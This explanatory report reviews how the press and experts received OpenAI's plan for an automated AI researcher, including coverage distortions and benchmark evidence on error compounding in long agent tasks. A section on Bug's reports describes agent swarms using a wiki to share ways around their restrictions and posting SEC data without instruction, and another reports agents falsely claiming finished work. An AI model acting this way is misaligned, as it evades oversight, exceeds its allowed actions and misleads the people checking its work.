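# How the press and experts received OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

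## What OpenAI announced, and when

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system is meant to carry out large research projects on its own. A more modest system, which the company calls a research intern, was due by September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have done most of the public talking about the plan. They first gave the two dates on a livestream on 28 October 2025. The plan returned to the news on 20 March 2026, when MIT Technology Review published an interview with Pachocki by Will Douglas Heaven.

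### The livestream of October 2025

OpenAI described the goal before it set any dates. In a talk in August 2025, Pachocki (2025), in *Automating Discovery*, called automating research "the big goal that we are working towards". He also described what OpenAI's models still lacked. One had just beaten all but one of the finalists in a ten-hour programming contest, and another had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad. But the programmer who won the contest had found an approach that the model never considered, and the other model failed completely on the sixth Olympiad problem, which also needed a fairly new idea. Pachocki said OpenAI was after that sort of new insight. A month later Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, discussed an automated researcher that could generate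 economically valuable ideas. The hosts billed it as "the bigger bet". Pachocki and Chen announced no deadline.

The main news on the October livestream was that OpenAI had reorganized itself as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Altman also went through the company's research goals, products and spending. The transcript, Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba (2025), *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, shows that Pachocki gave the dates first and Altman repeated them several minutes later.

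Pachocki presented the dates as internal planning targets that OpenAI was taking the "somewhat unusual step" of sharing. By September 2026 the company hoped to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", backed by a significant amount of computing power. It then hoped to have a system that could deliver larger research projects by itself, and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Before giving either date, he warned that OpenAI might be "quite wrong about them".

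Altman was less definite. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and he reminded viewers that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In a summary posted on X, he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal.

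Both men publicly endorsed the dates, though reporters tended to credit Pachocki. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* attributed the roadmap to him, and a writer at The Information highlighted his "very specific prediction". "Prediction" slightly overstates what he said. He was describing the dates OpenAI uses to plan and organize its work, which is a weaker claim than forecasting that the work will succeed.

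Altman explained OpenAI's choice of target in answer to a viewer who asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, a term that usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual work. Pachocki expected people to look back on these years as a period of transition, with no single moment of arrival. Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to define what that means, than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* featured that answer prominently. Altman did not define an automated AI researcher on the livestream, and neither man named a test by which an outsider could tell, in September 2026 or March 2028, whether OpenAI had succeeded.

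They also made other forecasts that are easy to confuse with this one. Altman thought AI might begin to make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. Pachocki said it was possible that superintelligence, by which he meant systems smarter than people on a large number of critical axes, was less than a decade away. That is a far bigger claim than an automated researcher, and he gave it no target date. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over many years on a little over 30 gigawatts of data centers and equipment, and Altman said the company would need much more if the research Pachocki described came to fruition.

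### The technology the plan rests on

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Giving such a model more time tends to improve its answers on hard problems, so OpenAI can use more computing power when the model answers a question, as well as during training. On the livestream, Pachocki said that it should be acceptable to use entire data centers for problems that really matter, such as scientific breakthroughs. Altman estimated in March 2026 that a hard question cost about a thousand times less to answer with GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model, than with o1, its first reasoning model.

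An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It takes an action, checks the result and chooses the next action. It can continue for hours without a new message from a person, while a simple chatbot waits for one after each reply.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer describes a job in ordinary language, and Codex reads and edits the files, runs the program, and tries again when something breaks. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with it. Pachocki told Heaven that Codex was a very early version of the AI researcher.

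Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. An automated researcher that worked on AI would be one way to start that loop. The Information called AI that does research to improve itself a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Pachocki had already said in *Automating Discovery* that automated research would become the core driver of AI progress. On the livestream, Altman imagined a time when the whole world would want to study the matter together before entering "a recursive self-improvement phase". Neither he nor Pachocki gave a date for that phase. A research intern that speeds up OpenAI's staff would contribute to the loop, but people would remain essential at every step. Even a full automated researcher could depend on people to choose its projects and provide the computing power to run them.

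### The interview of March 2026

Heaven (March 2026) reported in MIT Technology Review that Pachocki said the fully automated researcher was now OpenAI's "North Star", meaning the goal that guides its research. The phrase was not a codename, and OpenAI had no model or product called North Star. The company's codename for its next model that month was "Spud".

The two stages were the same as in October. The research intern was due by September 2026, and Pachocki now described it as a system to which people could delegate research tasks that would take a person a few days. The full system was to follow in 2028 and take on large projects by itself. Elsewhere, Pachocki has similarly distinguished the two by how long each would work mostly on its own. The new description of the intern was more concrete than anything on the livestream, although tasks that take a person a few days can require different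 abilities, as tidying up a data set and deciding which experiment is worth running do.

The kinds of problem named in the interview ranged from mathematics and physics to the life sciences, business and policy. Pachocki described the end result as a whole research lab inside a data center. The description was partly literal, since he had talked in October about devoting entire data centers to a single important problem.

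That range of subjects shows that the name is ambiguous. An "AI researcher" can be a researcher who studies AI, or an AI that does research in any subject. In October Pachocki had introduced the intern as help for OpenAI's own researchers, who study AI, but in the same presentation he said that the company organized its entire research program around the prospect of speeding up scientific discovery in general. The March interview put more weight on this wider meaning, which is much harder to deliver, since a system could be very useful to people who train language models and have little to offer a biologist. Pachocki also told Heaven why he expected models to work unaided for longer and how skill at coding might extend to other problems. He also discussed monitoring such systems and the power they could concentrate in a few hands.

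He was more cautious about his own use of AI than the headline goal suggested. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, a year earlier he had typed all his code himself in the text editor Vim, without even using autocomplete. The latest models changed his mind because AI could now finish in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. But he would not yet "let it take the reins and design the whole thing", and he added that the value of these tools depends on the person and the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was therefore still designing complex systems himself, which, by his own description, AI would need to be able to do within the next two years.

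### Altman's part in March

The interview quotes nobody from OpenAI except Pachocki. Nine days earlier, on 11 March 2026, Altman spoke at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the investment firm BlackRock. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remarks there on public skepticism toward AI. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, starts partway through the conversation. In the part it covers, Altman discusses the cost of computing power, energy, a new chip, competition with China, and jobs, but the automated researcher does not come up. His closest remark is about the point at which a chief executive, a president or a Nobel Prize-winning scientist can no longer do the job without heavy use of AI. He expected such jobs to increasingly involve supervising AI systems and deciding how far to trust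 their output. This describes people who work through AI but are still answerable for the decisions.

Later in the month, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo about a model called Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Spud had finished pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training, and Altman expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks that could "really accelerate the economy". OpenAI was shutting down its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities. The memo set no new date for an automated researcher.

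Altman is not known to have said anything about the researcher goal in March 2026. His nearest known statements on it are from the previous October and from June 2026, when he and Pachocki published a joint note titled "Built to benefit everyone". TechRadar reported that the note listed building an automated AI researcher as one of three main aims, along with accelerating the economy. OpenAI treats the October livestream as the origin of the targets. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, dates the intern goal to "last fall".

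### What they did not claim

Pachocki told Heaven that people would still be in charge of the "fully automated" system and would set its goals. He had said much the same on the livestream, when Altman asked him how people would find meaning once AI did most of today's work. He answered that "high level goal setting", the choice of which pursuits to follow, would remain human. On this account, a person would pick the question, and the system would then plan the work, carry it out and return a result.

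In October he offered this as something he expected about the future of work, in reply to a question he called philosophical. He did not describe a mechanism that would keep goal-setting in human hands, or say how detailed a human goal would have to be. A person could set the goal "find out whether this change to the training data helps" or the goal "find a better way to train this model", but the second would leave nearly every decision to the machine.

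Pachocki also did not expect AI systems to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028. This is consistent with his livestream remarks, in which he described intelligence as a curve, perhaps one with many dimensions, on which AI had already overtaken people in some respects but not in others. On that view, a system could run a research project well and still be worse than an ordinary adult at many things. Critics who object that AI will not equal the human mind by 2028 are disputing a claim he did not make. His plan does, however, depend on whether a system with large gaps in its other abilities can do research well.

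In their joint note of June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's purpose was not to automate everything but to let people make better decisions as AI improved their lives, TechRadar reported. This aim leaves open how much research people would still do if the system performed as planned.

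## How the press reported the plan

Most of the March 2026 coverage came from one article. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported an exclusive interview with Pachocki, and other outlets took their facts and quotations from it. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, credited the interview and quoted two people, both of whom had spoken to Heaven. ScatterAI (2026), an unsigned AI news digest, linked to Heaven's article as its source. The Indian news app Inshorts condensed a story from another Indian outlet, NewsBytes, so its readers were at least two steps from the interview. All of these sites relied solely on OpenAI's account of the plan.

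The coverage also made the plan look newer than it was. Heaven called it a "new grand challenge", although Pachocki and Altman had publicly given both dates almost five months earlier, and The Decoder had reported them at the time. Hvylya reported that OpenAI planned to have the research intern "within six months", which was correct but made the goal sound new and rushed. OpenAI had given itself about ten months at the October livestream, and nearly half of that time had passed when Pachocki spoke to Heaven.

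Heaven had expressed some doubt himself. He wrote that "such big claims aren't new" and gave examples from the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI itself. He added "OpenAI says" in parentheses to his statement that the 2028 system would tackle problems too large or complex for people. He also interviewed Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who has no connection to OpenAI. Shorter versions left out most of this. The blog DrWeb's Domain reposted the opening of Heaven's article, stopping just after Downey's praise for coding agents. Readers had to click through to find his warning about errors in long chains of tasks.

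### The reports that stayed close to the interview

The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* kept the substance of the interview but led with the tools' limits, whereas Heaven had led with the size of OpenAI's ambition. Its headline and opening reported Pachocki's admission that he would not yet let AI design a complex system. The article also kept his remark that people would stay in charge and set the goals, and his concern about concentrated power.

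This made the article more sober, but the admission is weaker evidence against the plan than its place in the headline suggests. Pachocki was talking about the models he used in March 2026, two years before the full system was due. The anecdote also shows how much the models had improved in a year.

Elsewhere, The Decoder made the plan sound firmer or broader than Heaven had. It wrote that the intern was "set to ship in September", which suggests a product for customers, but on the livestream Pachocki had talked about interns that would speed up OpenAI's own researchers. Heaven included "business and policy dilemmas" in his list of possible subjects, and The Decoder changed these to economics and politics. Politics is broader than advising on policy because it includes deciding whose aims should count.

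Hvylya kept more of what Downey, the outside expert, had said. It quoted his enthusiasm for coding agents and his caution that mistakes become more likely when a system has to chain tasks together. It also included his caveat that he had not yet tried the newest GPT-5 models, so his findings "might already be stale". Without that caveat, readers could easily have thought he was judging those models. But Hvylya left out Pachocki's remark that people would set the goals, so its readers did not learn what role OpenAI still had in mind for people.

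### How the claim changed

Agarwal (2026) summarized the plan for Inshorts in three sentences under the headline *OpenAI building fully automated AI researcher that needs no human help*. None of the three supports the headline. The closest is that the system could "independently tackle problems too complex for humans". Agarwal left out what Pachocki had told Heaven: "Of course, you still want people in charge and setting the goals." That remark contradicts the headline, because setting goals is a form of human help.

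The headline had some basis in Heaven's first paragraph, which described a system that could "go off and tackle large, complex problems by itself". But "no human help" is a stronger claim than "by itself", because it rules out even a manager who assigns the work and reads the result. People say that an employee finished a report by herself even when she had such a manager.

GReverse's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Research System by September 2026* (2026) went further, giving OpenAI "two and a half years to replace entire research departments" with a system that would work "without human intervention". Pachocki had speculated that data centers might eventually take over the work of whole corporations, leaving a handful of people to do what had once required a massive organization, but he gave no date. GReverse attached OpenAI's deadline to this speculation and overstated the time left, since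 March 2028 was only two years away. The headline also gave September 2026 as the date for the "autonomous AI research system", when only the intern was due then.

GReverse also told readers that "the question isn't whether it'll work", although Altman himself had warned that OpenAI might fail.

Some changes were smaller and easier to miss. *OpenAI Sets Fully Automated AI Researcher as 'North Star' Goal*, an unsigned summary, reported that OpenAI had "dubbed" its top priority the North Star, which made a figure of speech sound like the name of a project. The table below compares some of Heaven's and Pachocki's phrases with later versions.

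| In Heaven's article | In a later report |
|---|---|
| "working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do" | "the coherence and persistence of human experts" (*OpenAI Sets Fully Automated AI Researcher as 'North Star' Goal*) |
| "too large or complex for humans to cope with" | "too complex for humans" (Agarwal) |
| "a small number of specific research problems" | "small research problems" (Hvylya) |

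Changing "people" to "human experts" adds a claim about skill to a remark about stamina. Pachocki was comparing models with people who can keep working on a task without losing track of it, which most adults can do. Dropping "large" from the description of the problems has a similar effect. Some problems are beyond people only because they involve more work than any team could finish, and a system could solve those by working quickly and without rest. A problem that is too complex for people requires something closer to superior intelligence.

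Hvylya's change went in the other direction. Heaven wrote that the intern would handle a small number of problems, which could each be hard, while Hvylya described the problems themselves as small. TechRadar made a similar change six months later, when OpenAI announced that it had built the intern. OpenAI had described "well-defined research tasks", but the full headline of *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) called them "menial tasks". A well-defined task can still be very difficult, like any International Math Olympiad problem.

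Headlines had also exaggerated the plan well before the interview. In October 2025, TechRadar promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in the headline of an article about the answer in which Altman preferred the automated researcher to AGI as a target.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the disagreement between these reports comes from the word "autonomous". It can mean that a system works for days without guidance on a task somebody gave it, or that the system chooses what to work on. A laboratory technician who runs an assigned experiment alone over a long weekend is autonomous in the first sense, while the professor who decided that the experiment was worth running is autonomous in the second.

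OpenAI's own use of "autonomous" fits the sense of working unattended. Heaven quoted the company's phrase "an autonomous AI research intern", which applies the word to the lesser of the two systems. In September 2026 OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out tasks "under human direction", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A system can be both autonomous and under human direction only if "autonomous" means working unsupervised.

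The technical case that Pachocki made to Heaven was also about how long a system could keep working. In Hvylya's summary, GPT-4 could work coherently on a problem for much longer than GPT-3, even without special training for that. Reasoning models brought another jump because they were trained to backtrack and to break a problem into smaller parts. OpenAI was now training its systems on hard puzzles from mathematics and coding contests to extend that time further. In a contest, however, somebody else has already chosen the problem and made sure that it has an answer. Progress of this kind is therefore a good reason to expect models to work unattended for longer, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pick questions worth asking.

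Some writers nevertheless described a system that would choose its own research questions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote on the technology site eWeek that the AI would conduct original research "from start to finish", and research usually starts with choosing a question. AInauten's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a digest of Heaven's article of the same title, linked the plan to the older idea of an "AI Scientist" that forms and tests hypotheses on its own. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that the 2028 system could set its own research questions.

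These descriptions go beyond what Pachocki said but do not contradict him. People could set a broad goal, such as finding a cheaper way to train a language model, and the system could choose hundreds of its own questions to pursue it.

The two meanings also become harder to separate as jobs get longer. A person who assigns a task of a few hours can settle most of the important decisions in the instructions, but nobody can do that for a project lasting months, because later decisions depend on earlier results. A system working alone on such a project has to decide which results to follow up and which ideas to drop. OpenAI's step from an intern to a full researcher is therefore partly a step from working unattended to making these choices, even if people keep control of the final goal. The "no human help" headline was wrong about the plan, but it clumsily described a real reduction in how much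 people would decide.

### Judgments for and against

The most favorable comments were about the dates. Developments Today's *OpenAI's Next Grand Challenge* praised the timeline as concrete and near-term, unlike the vaguer promises about AGI that the industry had made for years. Hvylya called it among the most specific that any major lab had committed to. A specific date such as March 2028 makes it easier to hold a company to account. But OpenAI described the milestones less precisely than the dates, and without a public test of success, it was left to judge for itself whether it had met them. "Committed" is also too strong, since Pachocki had presented the dates as internal planning targets.

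ScatterAI saw the announcement as a sign of confidence. It argued that OpenAI would not put so much of its organization behind a general AI researcher unless the company believed the remaining gaps were engineering problems. If OpenAI was right, ScatterAI argued, the system would arrive much sooner than most outsiders expected. Separating engineering problems from missing ideas is sensible, because engineers can often estimate how long it will take to make a known method faster or more reliable, but nobody can predict when a missing idea will be discovered.

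The interview offered some support for this reading, since Heaven reported that Pachocki thought OpenAI already had most of what it needed. But companies also invest heavily in problems they do not know how to solve, so the investment alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed. And in August 2025 Pachocki had said that OpenAI's models still lacked new insight, which sounds more like a research problem than an engineering one.

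Other writers were skeptical. AInauten called the plan "the next escalation in the battle over AGI narratives", meaning a contest over who gets to describe the future of AI. The comparisons in Heaven's article make this somewhat plausible, since every leading lab had a grand phrase of its own. But the plan could still have substance even if publicity was a motive. OpenAI told Heaven that most of its technical staff were already using Codex, the tool that Pachocki regarded as an early version of the researcher.

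*OpenAI’s plan for an automated AI researcher*, another unsigned piece, was more concrete. It called the timeline bold for a company whose latest model, GPT-5, still made plenty of mistakes on scientific tasks. But OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.4 by then, and Downey had warned that his results might be out of date, so evidence about the original GPT-5 was a poor guide even to the models of March 2026. The piece described the goal more accurately than many others did, as software that could spend hours or days on a problem without "a human micromanaging every step". That description allows for a person to assign the work and check the result.

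### The OECD's hazard entry

The plan also appeared in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects and classifies news stories about AI. An "incident" involves harm that has already happened, and a "hazard" could plausibly lead to harm. *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028*, the monitor's entry about the October 2025 livestream, classed the plan as a hazard.

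According to the page, an AI system wrote the entry's summary and its explanation for the label. Under a notice on the page, the monitor's information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The entry therefore does not mean that the OECD has declared OpenAI's plan dangerous.

The entry's explanation calls significant harm plausible because of the system's "intended capabilities and scale of deployment", but does not describe how the harm might come about. It lists workers and the general public as the groups affected, without details. The entry drew on three news articles about the same livestream, from India Today, NewsBytes and eWeek. The software labeled the first two as hazards but classified Harvey's article for eWeek as only "complementary information", on the grounds that the risks in it were speculative.

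Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated" researcher. In the entry's AI-generated summary, this became "fully autonomous", a more alarming term, and the label beside the summary carries the name of an international organization. A reader who first learned of the plan from the entry would not have seen what Pachocki had said about the role of people.

### Bug's reports on OpenAI's agents

The monitor's entry recorded no actual harm. By September 2026, the Croatian technology site Bug was covering what OpenAI's agents had already done. Its article *OpenAI priznao* ("OpenAI admitted") described how a swarm of agents made about 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, in May and June. Some used account names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents used the wiki to exchange ways around their restrictions. Bug also reported widespread concern that OpenAI had known about the episode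 without promptly telling the public.

The article concluded that the danger comes less from a single superintelligent mind than from huge, connected swarms of half-intelligent agents, which are much harder to supervise. This bears directly on OpenAI's plan, because Heaven had described the 2028 system as one made of many agents working together.

Three weeks later, Bug.hr's *OpenAI zaustavio trening novih modela nakon neočekivanog ponašanja agenata* ("OpenAI stopped training new models after unexpected behavior by agents") covered the company's decision to pause training of its most advanced models. In one of the incidents behind the story, agents found public data on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Neither of the usual meanings of "autonomous" quite covers this, because people had given the agents their original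 task but hadn't asked them to post the data.

Bug.hr reported the pause alongside a political dispute over how fast AI should be developed. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for slower development, and lawmakers were pressing for firmer safety rules, but President Trump said the United States would not slow down and risk losing its lead over China. In the same month, Bug.hr's *OpenAI imenovao istaknutog kritičara Paula Christiana u upravni odbor* reported that OpenAI had appointed to its board Paul Christiano, a safety researcher described in the headline as a prominent critic. Christiano had warned that rapid AI development carried a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control.

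## The objection that errors add up over long tasks

Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory that builds its own research agents, warned Heaven about long chains of tasks. The odds of getting every task right fall as the chain grows, so his warning applies to any system that has to work alone for a long time, even one that only writes code. Downey also asked whether the success of coding agents would extend to other fields.

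The arithmetic behind the objection is short. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability p, that a job has n steps, and that all of them have to be right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, like separate tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of finishing the whole job is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

A system that gets 95% of its steps right would complete a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the job about 82% of the time. If the 95% system catches and fixes half of its errors, only 2.5% of its steps end in a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing the job rises to about 60%. This assumes that the fixes work and don't break anything else.

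| Steps with a lasting error | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that a single lasting error ruins the whole task, and that p stays constant. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and some of the differences make long tasks harder than the formula predicts.

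### The evaluation behind the remark

Downey was drawing on tests that he and his colleagues had run. Heaven did not name the tests, but they were almost certainly AstaBench, Ai2's set of tests for research agents. Downey is one of its authors, and its date and GPT-5 result match Heaven's report.

Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) built *AstaBench*, a set of more than 2,400 problems in four categories: understanding the scientific literature, writing and running code, analyzing data, and completing a research project from start to finish. They tested 57 agents on it. To make the comparison fairer, they supplied standard tools, including a search engine that excludes papers published after a cutoff date, and recorded what each agent cost to run.

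GPT-5 scored 44.0% overall in a simple agent loop not specialized for research, more than any other model in a general-purpose agent. Ai2's own Asta v0, which passes each type of problem to a specialized agent, scored 53.0%. GPT-5 scored about 55% on literature and on code, but only 30.5% on data analysis and 36.1% on whole projects.

The whole projects are the most relevant to Downey's point. Each one gives the agent a research question about language technology, such as whether prompts that work well for large models also improve small ones, and detailed instructions for investigating it. The agent must return a report, its code and its data, which a language model then checks against a list of requirements. Ai2's best agent met about 70% of the requirements on average, but none of its agents completed more than two of the 40 projects (5%) in full. Bragg and colleagues explained the gap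 with the same arithmetic. An agent with a 70% chance of getting each step right has about a 3% chance of getting ten steps right in a row. They did not report how often GPT-5 completed a project in full.

Even the partial scores were generous. As a check, Ai2 included an agent called Faker, which made up a report, code and data without doing any research. Faker scored 39% on the easier of the two sets of projects, compared with 30% for GPT-5. GPT-5 beat Faker on the harder set, 42% to 25%.

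More recent scores for the harder set of projects only partly support Downey's caveat that his results might be out of date. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took these scores from Ai2's leaderboard on 4 September 2026 for *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, a report on their own system, built at Zhejiang University in China.

| Agent | Average share of requirements met | Cost per project |
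|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, with a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6% | $15.21 |
| Ai2's simple loop, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5% | $11.45 |
| Asta Panda, an Ai2 agent from 2025 | 56.5% | $14.49 |
| Ai2's simple loop, with GPT-5.5 | 38.8% | $1.97 |
| Ai2's simple loop, with GPT-5 | 38.2% | $0.58 |

The leaderboard gives the 2025 agents lower scores than the original paper did, so its scores can be compared only with one another. Anthropic's Claude had moved well ahead of GPT-5, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had barely improved on GPT-5. GPT-5.5 also spent far less per project than the leading agents, so a bigger budget might have raised its score.

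Qiushi Engine met 416 of 507 requirements, or 82%, but fully completed only four of the 40 projects. This is close to what the formula predicts. The projects averaged between 12 and 13 scored requirements, and an 82% chance of meeting each one gives about an 8% chance of completing a project, or roughly three projects in total. Li and colleagues ran the system through its own interface with custom tools, so better working conditions may partly explain its lead over the other agents. They would not explain why it met so many requirements but completed so few projects.

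### Errors that come in clusters

Errors that cluster leave more projects intact than the formula predicts, even when the average error rate is the same. If an agent makes 100 errors across 100 projects, one error in each would spoil them all, but ten errors in each of ten projects would leave the other 90 clean.

Some of Qiushi Engine's errors did cluster. A project on extracting medication details from clinical text required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, two older models that the system could not access. The system missed six of the project's 13 requirements because the statistical tests and the comparison of model sizes also depended on those models.

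The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the length of task that each agent could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a version of the compounding formula explained the results. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, measured in human time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

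METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% success rate, which is within the margin of error.

The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

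Ord later changed his mind about the agents, concluding in 2026 that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Another researcher, Hamilton, fitted curves in which a value of 1 means a constant failure rate and lower values mean a falling one. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people about 0.37.

A falling failure rate would be good news for OpenAI, because an agent that had got through the first day of a project would be less likely to fail on the second. But Zhao shows that the data cannot establish a falling rate, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its jobs and 80% in the other half. It will finish about 51% of all its 10-step jobs. A single constant failure rate would then imply that it finishes about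 26% of 20-step jobs, but it will finish about 41%, nearly all of them easy ones. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works, even though its reliability never changes within any job.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If errors were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from tasks that are too hard for the particular agent. This is more hopeful than random errors would be, provided that someone can tell in advance which tasks are too hard. It also means that rerunning a failed task will often waste time.

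Errors can also lead to more errors, which makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. They were more likely to make a mistake when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

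A longer task can make a model less accurate even on the first steps. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same opening steps, once as a complete task and once as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task. Longer lists in the instructions accounted for the largest part of the drop. These tasks were artificial, but a real research project also comes with more material to read than a short assignment. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore overstate how accurately it would do the same kind of work within a long one.

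### Errors an agent can repair

Part of Pachocki's argument to Heaven for longer unaided work counts against the idea that one error ruins a job, though he was not answering Downey directly. If an agent can backtrack from a failed approach and has learned from contest puzzles to manage a problem's subtasks, it loses some time to an error but keeps working.

Good evidence shows that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR compared failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one would repeat the failed action. By September 2026, repairs made up 18% of the recorded stages of Qiushi Engine's work. In one project it went through 25 rounds of repair, fixing failed training runs and mismatched data formats, and met all 16 requirements.

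In another project, the system needed 22 rounds of repair and met only ten of 15 requirements. The software kept breaking, and the system reached its step limit before it had run repeated trials or tested which parts of its method mattered. Repair takes time and money that the rest of the job needs, and the simple calculation in which an agent fixes half its errors doesn't account for this.

An agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it, and a missing control experiment, unlike a crash, produces no error message. Qiushi Engine most often missed the requirements for repeated runs and statistical tests, which were incomplete in 16 of the 40 projects. In one case it stopped after only 13 steps with half of the requirements unmet. METR similarly found in 2025 that agents struggled without clear feedback and in tasks where they had to seek out information for themselves. Success on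 contest puzzles is therefore limited evidence of research ability, because a puzzle has a definite answer to check against, while a research report can look finished when required work is missing.

The clearest evidence comes from *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026), which tested agents on 97 scientific tasks in chemistry, materials science and biology. It gave agents fixed data and a list of files to deliver, and counted a task as complete only if the agent met every requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had the highest average score, 87.9 out of 100, but completed only 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). No other agent completed more. In analytical chemistry, average scores reached 87.6, but the best agent completed only 4% of the tasks. Among the unsuccessful runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 75.5% ended with the agent claiming it had finished.

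Full completion is a harsh standard. If a research intern hands over most of an analysis, the supervisor can often finish it and still save time, so the average scores in *FrontierChallenge* matter more for an intern than the pass rates. The false claims of completion are a bigger problem, because the supervisor has to check the whole analysis to find the missing part. They would matter even more in an automated AI researcher, which would base its next experiments on the unfinished work with nobody checking in between.

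Average scores are also lower on some tests. Edison Scientific asks agents to rebuild the analyses in published biology papers from the raw data and compares their output with the original results. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the company's ranking with an average score of 0.523 out of 1.

### What a lower error rate buys

Any suggestion in Downey's objection that p stays at its 2025 level has held up less well than the rest of it. Pachocki's most general argument, based on the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, was that better models work for longer even when nobody trains them to.

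The compounding formula supports him on this. A system that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing one of about 690 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, and an observer might conclude that progress had stalled. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* takes its title from this effect. Because errors compound, a lab that keeps removing them can greatly increase the length of task its models can complete, even when each gain in accuracy is small.

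METR's data showed gains of this kind. The length of task that the best agents could complete half the time doubled about every 207 days, and the length they could complete 80% of the time doubled about every 204 days. In Ord's model, the two rise together because halving the failure rate per minute doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given success rate.

In Ord's model, an agent that completes tasks of a certain length half the time can reach a 90% success rate only on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% only on tasks a seventieth as long. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, they would reach 99% on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

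Research does not always need that much reliability. A lab can let an agent try an idea ten times and keep the one attempt that worked, as long as checking the results takes much less work than producing them. That is often true of a change meant to make a program run faster, because the lab can time the program. But a claim about why a model behaves as it does may take as much work to check as the original experiment did.

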